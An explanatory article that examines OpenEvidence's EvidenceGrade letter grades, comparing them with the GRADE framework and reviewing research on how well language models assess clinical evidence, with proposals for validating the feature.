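Trials with disappointing results are the best-known example of missing evidence, since many are never published in a journal. Reviewers who search trial registries can at least find out that a study took place and that its results are missing. A tool that draws its answers only from published literature and guidelines can't detect this unless one of the papers it finds discusses the problem.

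Access to full text may matter too. By April 2026, OpenEvidence had also signed licensing deals with the publisher Wiley and with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which writes cancer guidelines. If software can read all of one paper but only the abstract of another, it has more text from the first to match to the doctor's question. It also has more detail about the first paper's blinding and missing patients, which abstracts often leave out.

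When a language model wrote a review of research on how training one limb strengthens the other, 52 of its 62 citations came from open-access sources, according to *Peer-reviewed by human experts*. It is unknown whether OpenEvidence favors its partners' journals. Lotan and colleagues found that most of its references were recent and from high-impact journals, which could reflect either a preference for partners' journals or a design that favors prominent research. Librarians at Quinnipiac University say they don't know exactly what is in the company's training data or when it adds more.

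The clearest imbalance is geographical. In June and July 2025, Benjamin and colleagues had 11 clinicians in six countries ask OpenEvidence standard questions that named each clinician's country and institution. Most of the references still came from the United States, and none came from the Global South. For a child with a fever in Kenya, the tool did not list malaria as a possible cause. American doctors may not notice this imbalance, but it can affect their patients too, because much of the evidence on a treatment may come from abroad, as with the allergy drug for hives.

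A biased search can affect a grade. Suppose, to simplify, that researchers have run ten trials of a drug, all the same size. Five found 30% fewer strokes and five found no difference, so the average reduction is about 15%. If a search returns four of the favorable trials and one that found no difference, the average reduction appears to be about 24%. The results also look more consistent than they are, since four of the five papers agree.

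Software could score those five papers perfectly and still grade the evidence too high, because nothing in them shows that the other five exist. The grade may also be too low if the search misses one large, well-run trial.

Duplicates cause a related problem. Researchers often publish several papers about the same patients, and a reference list may include both a meta-analysis and the trials it pooled. Software that misses the overlap will count the same patients more than once and treat the repetition as agreement. The language model that reviewed limb training made a more basic version of this mistake when it listed copies of the same work on different websites as separate references.

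A grade can describe only the papers the search retrieved. Systematic reviewers face the same limit, but they publish their search strategy so that others can check for missed papers, while a doctor using OpenEvidence has only the reference list to check.

### The same question a month later

OpenEvidence can also cite different papers when the same query is repeated. Martyniuk and McNeil asked it twice, from the same account, for cervical screening guidelines for women aged 18 to 30. They used DeepConsult, a mode that produces a long report and is much slower than the standard search. The report had 13 references on April 15, 2026, and 23 on May 13, at least 10 of them new.

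For comparison, the top article on the subject in UpToDate, a reference work that experts write and update, had 74 references going back to 1984. The oldest reference in either DeepConsult report was from 2017.

This was a single query, run before EvidenceGrade existed, so it can't show that letter grades are unstable. The extra papers may have been minor. If both reports relied on the same major guidelines and trials, a sensible grading method would have given them the same letter. Some of the change may also have been an improvement, because new research appears all the time and the company keeps updating the tool.

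But the evidence on cervical screening can't have changed much in four weeks. If the standard search varies as much as DeepConsult did, two doctors who ask the same question could get grades based on different papers. This is most likely to matter when the evidence is near the border between two grades, or when the answer depends on one or two studies that a search might miss.

This kind of variation is common among AI tools. In the test by Ettien and colleagues, most of the six tools gave different librarians largely different citations for the same request. Human raters disagree too, but two people rating the same systematic review start from the same list of studies. Two EvidenceGrade letters could differ because of the search, the scoring or both.

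Researchers could measure the effect fairly easily by asking OpenEvidence a few hundred treatment questions several times over a month, from different accounts, and recording the references and letter grades. If the grades stayed the same while the references changed, doctors would have less reason to worry about the search. If the grades changed too, researchers could have the system score a fixed set of papers repeatedly to find out how much of the variation came from the scoring.

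## How the papers become a letter

After the search returns papers, EvidenceGrade scores each one for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model then weighs the whole set by the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly the results apply to the question. Nadler described this process in Fierce Healthcare and said it mirrors how an expert methodologist would appraise a body of evidence.

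Consistency, precision and directness correspond to three of GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down. The strength of the study design serves roughly the same purpose as GRADE's starting level.

### Many scores, one letter

Nadler doesn't define the three scores. Relevance presumably means how well a paper matches the question, and quality probably covers the study's design and conduct. Certainty is harder to interpret, because in GRADE it describes all the evidence on an outcome rather than individual papers. He may mean the precision of the paper's result.

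How the system combines the scores matters as much as the scores themselves. Suppose the search returns one large trial that scores 90 out of 100 and four case reports that score 20 each. The average is 34, which is too low because four case reports can't make a good trial less reliable. Using only the best paper's score gives 90, which is sensible here but would be misleading if a second large trial had found the opposite. iatroX's *Best Evidence-Graded Medical AI Tools* warns about averages because a composite figure can hide disagreement between studies.

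A trained model learns from examples how to get from a set of papers to a grade, so it doesn't have to follow simple rules like these. It can handle both situations if the examples include them, but nobody can check the letter by hand.

### The published meanings

The table shows what each OpenEvidence letter means, as reported by Fierce Healthcare, next to the GRADE level in the same position. A prospective cohort is a group of people researchers enroll and then follow over time. A registry is an ongoing database of patients with a certain disease or treatment.

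| Letter | Evidence behind the answer | GRADE level in the same position |
|---|---|---|
| A | The best designs achievable for the question, such as randomized trials, rigorous systematic reviews, good prospective cohorts or registries, or a current evidence-based guideline that makes a strong recommendation | High: the true effect is very likely similar to the estimate |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations on at least one axis, such as modest sample sizes, surrogate outcomes, moderate imprecision, or observational evidence for a treatment question | Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate |
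| C | Weaker designs, such as narrative reviews and expert opinion, or stronger designs with serious limitations on several axes | Low: the true effect might be markedly different |
| D | Case reports, case series, preclinical research, or reasoning from biological mechanisms, which only hint at the direction of an effect | Very low: the true effect is probably markedly different |
| U | The system can't assign a grade | None |

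A GRADE level describes how far an estimate may be from the truth, while the letters mostly describe what kind of research supports the answer. A letter and a GRADE level in the same row therefore don't necessarily match, even though Essential Evidence Plus' *Evidence grading taxonomies* lists A as the code for GRADE's high level. They will often agree, because better designs tend to produce better estimates, but in several kinds of case they can differ by two levels or more.

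### When a cohort can earn an A

An A requires the best study design achievable for the question, which is a cohort study for questions about the course of a disease. GRADE raters also give cohort evidence a starting rating of high for these questions.

EvidenceGrade and GRADE can disagree about treatments. Suppose a registry of 2,000 poisoned patients shows that 10% of those who received an antidote died, compared with 15% of those who didn't. No ethics committee would approve a trial that withheld the antidote, so the registry is the best achievable design and could earn an A. GRADE raters would start this evidence at low and probably leave it there, because the effect isn't large enough to raise the rating. If the patients who got the antidote also reached the hospital sooner, that could explain the whole difference in deaths.

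OpenEvidence's definitions also support a B here, because they list observational evidence for a treatment question as a limitation. They don't specify which rule takes precedence when a trial is impossible.

Grading against what is achievable has some merit, because a doctor who treats rare diseases or emergencies isn't shown a poor grade for every answer, and an A means that waiting for better research is pointless. But the hidden differences between patients are just as large when a trial is impossible as when one is possible but hasn't been run, so a doctor who reads the antidote's A as "we can be sure this works" would be wrong.

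The system's label for a study can matter even more. The colonoscopy study that counted bowel perforations had no comparison group. It could earn an A if the software labels it a prospective cohort, but it gets a D if the software labels it a case series. GRADE raters can still rate it high.

### Reviews and guidelines

A rigorous systematic review can also earn an A, but it may conclude that the evidence is poor. iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* suggests that testers try hard cases such as a meta-analysis of weak studies. The review of compression stockings is a milder example, since its evidence was strong on deep clots but weak on swelling. If the system looks only at the type of paper, a doctor who asks about swelling will also see an A.

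OpenEvidence has good reason to rank these reviews highly, because the reviewers have already done the exhaustive search. Many reviews also include a GRADE rating for each outcome. EvidenceGrade could adopt the rating for the outcome in the question, at least for the Cochrane reviews that OpenEvidence already shows. The company didn't say in either of its July releases whether EvidenceGrade does this.

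An OpenEvidence answer can earn an A from a guideline's strong recommendation, but GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. *Evidence Grades*, a Mount Sinai library guide, describes a common notation in which a number (1 or 2) shows the strength of the recommendation and a letter (A, B or C) shows the quality of the evidence. A strong recommendation based on poor evidence is therefore a 1C, yet an OpenEvidence answer that cites it could get an A.

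The sepsis guideline strongly recommends early antimicrobial drugs for children in shock despite weak evidence, and that strong recommendation could qualify an answer for an A. The panel's advice on oxygen levels has equally uncertain evidence but is only conditional, so it wouldn't qualify for an A in the same way. Two answers with equally weak evidence could therefore get very different letters.

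For the child in shock, the A may well be more useful than a D, because a doctor who sees a D might hesitate over antibiotics, and the delay could be fatal. Cases like this are also uncommon, and most of the time a strong recommendation is a decent sign of good evidence.

An A can then mean either that researchers have measured an effect well or that a panel is convinced doctors should act. A doctor who wants to explain to the parents how much is known about a treatment needs the first meaning, but can't tell which one applies. Showing the panel's recommendation next to the grade, instead of including it in the grade, would preserve both pieces of information.

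### Expert opinion above case reports

EvidenceGrade puts expert opinion in C and case series in D. An older scale reproduced by Essential Evidence Plus reverses that order, with case series at level 4 and expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal at level 5, the lowest. GRADE has no level for expert opinion. Its raters ask what the experts have observed, then rate those observations.

EvidenceGrade ranks expert opinion above case series, which can produce odd results. A specialist might give a drug to six patients with a rare skin disease and see all of them improve. A journal article describing the patients would be a case series and get a D, while a commentary saying that the drug works in her experience would be expert opinion and get a C, even though readers would learn less about the patients from it.

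In other cases the order makes sense. C also covers narrative reviews, and a specialist's review may draw on dozens of trials, including some that the search missed. Such a review is usually worth more than a report of one patient, even if the specialist chose the trials without a stated method. And for many everyday questions, such as how often to check a stable patient's blood results, opinion may be almost the only evidence. Giving these answers a D or a U would be harsh if experienced doctors agree on them.

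The company could probably keep most of the benefit by grading reviews and opinions separately. It could base the grade of a review that cites trials on those trials, and lower an opinion that cites nothing to D.

### Bias goes unnamed

Nadler's account doesn't mention risk of bias or publication bias, but that doesn't prove the system ignores them. The quality score may well cover blinding and missing patients, and the definition of an A requires reviews to be rigorous and cohorts to be well conducted. But the limitations the company gives as examples all concern size, precision, outcomes or the choice of design, not how well researchers carried out a study.

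It is understandable that a fast tool doesn't make a full assessment, since even experienced reviewers need hours per study. A rough judgment from incomplete information might be worse than none, because it would look as if somebody had checked the study.

Even so, a study's design alone is a poor guide to bias. The pneumonia trials were all randomized, but the weaker ones found a much larger benefit from corticosteroids than the stronger ones did. Software that used only the label "randomized trial" would rate them equally. The problem may also be growing. In an August post about a study of mass-produced research papers, the GRADE Working Group (2026) says careful appraisal is more important than ever and tells readers to look out for formulaic methods, implausible findings and selective reporting of outcomes, all of which can occur in a paper that describes its design correctly.

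Publication bias is harder to detect, even for human raters. If the software had access only to the published antidepressant trials, their results would appear very consistent. According to iatroX, OpenEvidence concedes in its blog post that important negative studies may be underrepresented among the papers it retrieves. The software could at least look for sets of small trials that the manufacturer paid for.

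### B or C for the three heart trials

The example of the hypothetical heart drug shows how much the definitions leave to judgment. GRADE raters rated the evidence from its three randomized trials as low certainty. They took off one level for imprecision and another because the drug works through the kidneys and the trial patients were decades younger than the doctor's.

It is easy to argue for a B. Randomized trials are a suitable design, 600 patients is a modest number, and the interval is wide but still informative. The definition of a B mentions modest sample sizes and moderate imprecision, and it allows limitations on more than one axis.

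A C is just as easy to defend. The trials have a strong design with limitations on at least two axes, precision and directness. In GRADE, a problem is "serious" if it lowers the rating by one level and "very serious" if it lowers it by two. In those terms, this evidence has two serious limitations, which is close to the definition of a C.

The choice therefore depends on whether the limitations are "notable" or "serious". The published definitions don't include a boundary between the two or a threshold for a worthwhile effect, although the GRADE rating depended on such a threshold.

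The letter may also depend on how much information the software has about the drug. To detect the indirectness, it has to connect the patients' ages with failing kidneys. If it uses only abstracts that leave out how the drug works, it may detect only the imprecision and assign a B.

### Counting the same patients twice

Suppose the three trials had 200 patients each, and the search returns all three along with the meta-analysis that pooled them. The doctor sees four references. Software that adds up the patients in each reference gets 1,200, but only 600 people took part.

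This makes the result look more precise than it is. A confidence interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so doubling the patients makes it about 30% narrower. The real interval runs from 0.60 to 1.07, which includes 1, the value for no effect. If the software counts everyone twice, the interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.98, and an inconclusive result looks like a benefit. If the system also missed the problem with the patients' ages, it could conceivably even give the evidence an A.

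GRADE raters who wanted at least 10 fewer admissions per 1,000 patients would still be cautious, because the false interval includes a reduction of only 2. A model that mainly checks whether the interval rules out zero effect would miss this reason for caution. If the list also includes a guideline that relies on the same meta-analysis, the doctor sees five sources that seem to agree but all depend on the same 600 people.

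Double counting can also distort consistency. Imagine that researchers follow 5,000 nurses for 20 years and publish four papers, each of which links a certain diet to fewer strokes. A second team follows 5,000 teachers, finds no link and publishes one paper. The evidence looks consistent because four of the five papers report a link, but only two groups of people were studied, and their results differ.

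This overlap is common in real literature. The team that timed its bias assessments found 496 reports of 129 studies, or nearly four per study, according to the GRADE Working Group (2026). OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 citations per answer in the test by Lotan and colleagues, so the same patients could easily appear more than once.

The company knows about the problem. According to iatroX, it acknowledges both kinds of double counting in its blog post.

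Software could catch many of these cases. Most recent trials have a registration number, which stays the same across papers, and a meta-analysis lists the studies it includes. Cohorts are harder to match because their papers may use different names or cover different subgroups. The software shouldn't discard the extra papers, because a second report on the same trial may have longer follow-up or be the only one that covers side effects.

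### The comparison with GRADE's own criteria

The GRADE Working Group has four minimum criteria for saying that raters used GRADE to assess evidence. Based on its public description, EvidenceGrade doesn't clearly meet any of them.

OpenEvidence defines its letters by types of research and their limitations. It doesn't specify the range or threshold that GRADE's definition of certainty requires. Nadler names only three of the eight grounds that raters must consider. He doesn't mention a large effect or a dose-response gradient, either of which can raise a GRADE rating.

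GRADE also requires a separate rating for each important outcome, including harms, while OpenEvidence's releases describe one grade per answer. According to iatroX's comparison of graded tools, the letter applies to individual claims. That would be closer to GRADE, but to meet its requirement the system would still have to grade harms the answer doesn't mention.

EvidenceGrade comes closest to meeting the remaining criterion, which requires at least a clear description of the evidence and the methods. Doctors can see the references and a visual summary, but they would also need a record of the search and of the judgment on each paper.

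This is consistent with the company's weaker claim that EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE. But the feature has GRADE in its name, and both releases mention that Cochrane and the World Health Organization use the framework, so a doctor could easily mistake an A for a GRADE rating of high. iatroX calls the feature "GRADE-inspired", which seems about right, though as a competitor it has an interest in the distinction.

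### What OpenEvidence has and hasn't explained

The launch release refers readers to the blog post for how the company's lead physicians developed the feature. The two releases and Nadler's account explain the general approach and what the letters mean, but they leave out most of what an outsider would need to reproduce a grade:

- **Weights.** They don't say how much design, consistency, precision and directness each count, or whether a very good result on one can make up for a poor result on another.
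- **Thresholds.** They give no cut-offs for a "modest" sample, "moderate" imprecision or a "serious" limitation.
- **Training data.** They don't say which examples the model learned from or who graded them. If the examples came from Cochrane reviews, the model learned from questions that already had a formal review, and the company promotes it for the questions that don't.
- **Reading.** They don't say whether the system scores the full text of a paper or only its abstract.
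- **Changes.** OpenEvidence expects the feature to improve with clinicians' help, but it doesn't say whether doctors will be told when a new version would give an old answer a different letter.

Some secrecy is defensible. Competitors could copy a published method, and drug companies could learn to write abstracts that score well. A trained model also may not have a short list of weights to publish, because what it learned is spread over a very large number of internal settings.

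But OpenEvidence has set itself a high standard of openness. In its July 20 release, it criticizes rivals whose human reviewers check answers "behind closed doors", and says that evidence grading happens in the open, where clinicians can judge it for themselves. Clinicians can judge the references that way, but they need to know the rules to judge how the references become a letter. In its post on the timing study, the GRADE Working Group (2026) argues more generally that knowing how raters made an assessment is as important as knowing what they concluded.

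The company could answer much of this criticism without giving away its model. It could publish a few hundred graded questions, with the papers, the score for each paper and the reason for the letter. Methodologists could then grade the same papers themselves and see where they disagree. So far, no public evaluation shows how closely the scores match expert appraisal, according to iatroX's *Does Explaining Evidence Help Doctors Learn?*

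## How well language models judge the strength of evidence

Nobody appears to have published a validation of EvidenceGrade in its first five months. Neither OpenEvidence's launch release nor Nadler's account to Fierce Healthcare included accuracy figures. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* covers eleven studies of OpenEvidence, but its search ended in January 2026, before the letter grades existed. The company probably has some figures of its own, because developers who train a model normally test it on examples they kept out of the training data.

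Researchers have tested other language models on similar tasks. Their results don't measure how well EvidenceGrade performs, but they show which parts of grading are hard for software. The tests mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

### Grading a claim without its studies

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports the least encouraging result. In its experiment, 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, rated the evidence behind short clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Without examples in the prompt, the median model chose the right level for 22.2% of the claims, below the 25% expected from random guessing. That median excludes six models that gave no usable ratings. Adding eight graded examples to the prompt didn't help.

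A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its internal states, before it produces any words. Tayebi Arasteh then recorded these numbers at the final word of each claim and fitted a linear estimator, a simple statistical formula, to predict the claim's grade from them. The full set contained 20,611 graded claims, including 3,093 used for the final test.

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the "very low" grade, this is the percentage of random pairs, each with one claim graded very low and one graded otherwise, in which the estimator assigns a higher probability of "very low" to the claim with that grade. Random guessing would score 50 and a perfect estimator 100. Averaged over the four grades, the median model's internal states gave an AUROC of 71.8, so they contained information about the grade that the model's stated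 ratings lacked.

With the median model, the estimator chose the right grade 47.0% of the time. A program that always answered "low" would have done slightly better, because 48.5% of the test claims were graded low.

The information was also mostly about wording. A program that only counted words and word fragments, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 78.9, and adding the internal states made its predictions worse. The claims came from three grading systems. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the estimator on two of them and tested it on the third, the AUROC fell to 52.0, barely better than chance. Results on unfamiliar medical topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The scores were highest on topics where the estimator could simply recognize a claim's source.

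The labels also made the test unusually hard. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports, and their grades depended on where each trial ranked there on a risk-of-bias score. Nobody can work out that rank from a sentence such as "The drug reduced pain." Roughly three-quarters of the claims labeled high described practices that later trials had overturned, and the label reflected how strong the evidence had seemed before those trials. If a model answered "low" because of the reversal, its answer counted as an error.

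EvidenceGrade uses the retrieved papers, and OpenEvidence trained its model for the task, so the experiment doesn't suggest that its letter grades are random. But the experiment is a good reason to distrust a grade that a general chatbot gives based on the claim alone. It also somewhat supports OpenEvidence's decision to build a separate grading step. A separate estimator that only flagged weakly supported claims reached an AUROC of 69.2, though a plain text classifier did about as well.

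The wording result also matters for trained systems. If most examples of strong evidence contain words like "randomized" and "placebo-controlled", a model can learn to recognize those words without learning to judge a trial. It will then do well on similar examples but may fail on others. Testers could check for this by rewording an abstract without changing its facts and seeing whether the letter grade changes.

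### Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test of 284 questions built from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question compares an outcome under two treatments. One, for example, compares a device implanted through a blood vessel with drugs for preventing strokes. For each question, a model receives the studies that the reviewers used and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

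DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, with 62.4% of answers correct, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Extra medical training didn't help and usually lowered the score. Among the larger models, size made little difference.

The models did better when the Cochrane authors were more certain of the evidence. They did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", often picking a firmer answer instead. DeepSeek V3 matched the review's conclusion 92% of the time when every study on its own pointed to it, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific skepticism toward weak findings. The pattern remained when they prompted the models to describe each study's design and patients and to grade its evidence.

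Lack of skepticism is a plausible but probably incomplete explanation. Several trials may each be too small to show a benefit that becomes clear when reviewers pool them. A model that misses this benefit has either pooled the results incorrectly or not pooled them at all. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, so they may have lacked the details that made the reviewers doubt a trial. The researchers didn't ask human experts to answer the same questions from the same material, so it is hard to say how far 62% is below what a person would score.

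MedEvidence didn't test OpenEvidence or include GRADE ratings, but its results suggest that a letter grade would be most useful when a model writes a confident answer from uncertain studies. A C or D next to that answer could show readers that the evidence is weaker than the answer implies. This only works if the grading model detects a weakness that the writing model missed, and two similar models may well miss the same weaknesses.

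### Rating a whole body of evidence

A few systems produce GRADE ratings, including URSE, a proof-of-concept tool that applies a fixed algorithm based on an adaptation of GRADE. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), published in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, compared URSE with human raters on 115 Cochrane reviews of randomized trials. URSE gave the same rating as the humans for 63.2% of the reviews, with a kappa of 0.44 (moderate agreement).

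URSE did better on most of the individual judgments. Its accuracy was 97% for imprecision, which it judged by the number of participants, 98% for the quality of the review's methods, 90% for inconsistency and 73% for risk of bias. If errors on these four judgments are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.73, or about 62%, which is very close to the tool's overall agreement. The match may be partly luck, since real errors can overlap or cancel out, but a few fairly accurate judgments can still combine into a much less accurate overall rating.

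*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger system that uses several language model agents to help experts write guidelines. Two agents rate the evidence separately, and an expert steps in when they disagree. The researchers took 12 questions about eye disease from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the British health service, and compared GUIDE's ratings of 300 evidence profiles with NICE's own. The table shows the results next to URSE's.

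| Judgment | URSE, match with human raters | GUIDE with an expert, match with NICE |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 73% | 83% |
| Inconsistency | 90% | 89% |
| Imprecision | 97% | 92% |
| Indirectness | – | 90% |
| Final rating | 63% | 86% |

The two systems rated different evidence, so the columns don't show which one is better. But risk of bias was the hardest judgment for both.

Lin and colleagues also ran the system without experts. Agreement on the final rating fell from 86% to 69%, and on risk of bias from 83% to 70%. This run used a single agent based on GPT-4.1, so part of the drop may come from losing the second agent. The 69% figure is still more relevant to EvidenceGrade, which has to produce a letter grade while the doctor waits, with no time for an expert to check it. GUIDE also started from NICE's own materials at each step, while EvidenceGrade depends on whatever its search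 finds.

The experts spent only about five minutes on the ratings for each question, because the system sent them just the disagreements. But two agents can make the same mistake. When GUIDE extracted data from the trials, for instance, every remaining error was a missing number that had triggered no alert. Asking a model twice, or asking two models, is therefore a useful check, but agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

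GUIDE did well in a live update of a NICE guideline on lens implants for cataract patients. The agents took 47 minutes to assess the evidence, and the experts took about 25. A separate team working without AI spent eight hours on this step, and its ratings and reasons for lowering them were broadly similar to GUIDE's. The result is encouraging but limited, because the update covered only one question.

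If people make the difficult judgments first, rules can combine them into an overall rating almost perfectly. *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* (Kamso, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) did this with ratings of each study's risk of bias and indirectness, along with measures of inconsistency. The automated rating matched the reviewers' consensus in all 292 comparisons that rested on a single study and in 96% of the other 82. The reviewers saw the suggested rating before they confirmed or changed it, which probably raised the agreement somewhat.

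The GRADE Working Group is also building its own tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system of explicit decision rules with human oversight, with generative AI features planned for later. A first version is online, but the developers are still evaluating it and the group hasn't formally approved it. A commentary by the Core GRADE team on the EBHC Conference website argues that AI tools could streamline technical tasks but can't yet replace the judgment that Core GRADE requires.

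Explicit rules are easier to check than a trained model because anyone who disagrees with a rating can find the step that produced it. But the rules depend on good inputs, such as a risk-of-bias rating for each paper. Doctors don't supply these ratings with their questions, so OpenEvidence has to get them from software or do without them.

### Why risk of bias is so difficult

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' judgments of 200 trials with published human ones. ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 each received the full text of the trials. Kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on the 100 trials that reviewers had assessed with Cochrane's original tool, and from 0.06 to 0.13 on the 100 they had assessed with the newer RoB 2.

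The RoB 2 result is very low, but trained human reviewers using that tool also typically reach agreement of only 0.15 to 0.20, according to Nyrhi and colleagues. Even an excellent model can't score well when much of the disagreement is among the reviewers it has to match.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* shows that models' measured accuracy depends on which human judgments they are compared with. Across six areas of RoB 2, the same model judgments averaged 65% accuracy against the published Cochrane assessments but 74% against reviewers who assessed the trials for the study. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports overall agreement well above that of some pairs of human reviewers, but clearly below the roughly 80% that the best pairs reach.

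Models also differ in whether they judge evidence too strictly or too leniently. Most models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested on RoB 2 were too strict. Human reviewers had given a high-risk rating to only 38% of the trials that ChatGPT o3 rated at high risk of bias. The GPT-4.1 agent in the GUIDE experiment was often too lenient. If a trial report contained the word "sealed", as in sealed envelopes, the agent tended to assume that staff couldn't foresee which treatment came next, while experts noticed that the report left out other details they needed. Other models' errors therefore don't show whether EvidenceGrade's letters are too generous or too harsh.

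Some failures look fixable. The four models couldn't retrieve trial protocols even after finding the registration numbers, so they couldn't compare what the researchers planned with what they reported. A company could connect its system to the registries, but this wouldn't solve everything. ChatGPT o3's overall agreement on RoB 2 didn't improve when Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the human judgments on selective reporting for trials without a protocol.

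Somewhat newer models are also uneven. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* compared GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human raters on 1,423 articles. Agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, depending on the model and the aspect of quality. It was generally lowest for sampling, data analysis and the evidence that a study's measurements were valid. These were education studies rather than drug trials, so the results may not apply to EvidenceGrade.

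Models also give inconsistent judgments when they assess the same trial again. A second researcher in Nyrhi's team repeated every assessment in a new session. Each model's agreement with its own earlier judgments ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 on the older tool and from 0.34 to 0.52 on RoB 2. The trials were the same, so differences in search can't explain the changes. The team used ordinary web chats, though, and a company can make its outputs more stable because it has more control over its settings.

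### How to test EvidenceGrade

A direct test would compare EvidenceGrade's letters with ratings by people trained in GRADE who haven't seen the letters. Researchers could start with 400 questions, 100 each about the benefits of treatments, harms, diagnosis and prognosis. Each question should concern one outcome, since a single letter for several claims has no clear equivalent in human ratings. The groups need to be fairly large because even with 100 diagnostic questions, 65 matches would give a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 74%.

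Testing EvidenceGrade on questions from Cochrane reviews would save a lot of work, because the reviews already include ratings of the evidence. But Cochrane says its publishing partner Wiley is licensing the database of reviews to OpenEvidence, so EvidenceGrade could copy the ratings without judging the evidence itself.

One solution is to ask the questions shortly before a new review comes out, when its ratings are finished but not yet public. Another is for OpenEvidence to exclude Cochrane reviews, and guidelines that rely on them, from half of the runs. The difference between the two halves would show how much EvidenceGrade depends on existing appraisals. The runs without these sources matter more, because they resemble cases where no formal review covers the question.

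The company would also have to disclose which reviews it used in training. If a test question came from one of them, the model may have memorized the rating. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that evaluations in this field rarely include safeguards that outsiders can verify. Lin and colleagues did better than most by running an extra test on six questions from guidelines published after their model's training data ended. But GUIDE's search found somewhat different studies from NICE's, which made the certainty ratings hard to compare.

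Existing ratings aren't enough on their own. At least two trained people should rate each question without seeing each other's work, and a third should settle their disagreements. The agreement between the first two is a realistic target for EvidenceGrade. If their agreement is 0.70 and EvidenceGrade's agreement with the final ratings is 0.65, it is doing nearly as well as another expert would.

The raters should also assess two sets of evidence, the papers EvidenceGrade retrieved and everything a proper search can find. If EvidenceGrade's letters match the ratings of the retrieved papers but not the ratings of all the evidence, the problem is the search. The raters should assign a letter under OpenEvidence's published definitions as well as a GRADE level, to show whether the software applied its rules badly or the rules differ from GRADE. For example, an A for the registry of poisoned patients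 might follow the company's rules correctly and still differ from GRADE by two levels.

### Counting large errors more heavily

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which doesn't suit an ordered scale. In *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, ChatGPT-4o assessed 84 trials and never confused low risk of bias with high, but it rated 19 of the 52 trials that Cochrane authors had placed in the middle category as high risk. Ordinary kappa counts each of those 19 disagreements as heavily as it would count a low-risk trial rated high risk.

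Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose experts rate 40 questions, ten at each GRADE level, and two systems grade the same questions with letters, where A counts as high, B as moderate and so on. Each system gives each letter ten times and matches the experts on 24 questions. System 1 misses the other 16 by one level, while System 2 misses them by two.

Both systems agree with the experts 60% of the time and would agree 25% of the time by chance. Ordinary kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47 for both.

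The simplest form of weighted kappa uses the average distance from the experts' ratings instead. Random letters would be 1.25 levels away on average.

| | Average distance | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 16 × 1 / 40 = 0.4 levels | 1 − 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.68 |
| System 2 | 16 × 2 / 40 = 0.8 levels | 1 − 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.36 |

A doctor would be much better off with System 1, and only the weighted figure shows this. Another common version of the weighted figure squares the distances between grades, which raises System 1's score to 0.84 even though its letter grades are the same. The researchers should therefore choose the version before they see the results.

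Weighted kappa doesn't show whether the grades are too high or too low. A doctor could prescribe a useless drug because very uncertain evidence got an A, or withhold a good one because solid evidence got a D. The researchers should count grades that are too high separately from those that are too low. They should also report every U, because a system could improve its score by not grading the difficult questions.

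Repeat runs would show how stable the letter grades are. Some should be done on the same day, because OpenEvidence may update the system during the test.

iatroX suggests adding deliberately difficult cases, such as a strong trial that contradicts observational studies, or a side effect so rare that few studies could have detected it. These cases belong in a separate group. They would be too unusual to represent a doctor's normal questions, but they may expose faults that an average hides.

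Agreement with experts is only an indirect measure, because experts can be wrong. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested whether grades predict how stable a finding remains as new studies appear. If evidence deserves a high grade, new studies should seldom change the estimate much. Researchers could apply this test to EvidenceGrade by saving a few thousand grades now and checking in five years whether findings graded A had changed less than those graded C.

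## What the grade does not check: whether the answer is right

Even if every letter grade matched an expert's rating of the evidence, some answers would still be wrong. EvidenceGrade scores the papers behind an answer, and Nadler's account of the process includes no step that compares the answer with those papers. OpenEvidence may well check its answers in some other way, but the grade doesn't show the result.

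*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes EvidenceGrade as a way to help clinicians decide how much to trust an answer and its citations. Good evidence is one reason to trust an answer, but the answer also has to report that evidence correctly and apply it to the right patient.

### Strong papers behind a wrong answer

Suppose three large, well-run trials show that 5 mg a day of a drug prevents strokes. If the language model writes "50 mg", the trials are still just as strong, so the answer could get an A despite the dangerous dose. A doctor would find the mistake only by opening the references or already knowing the dose.

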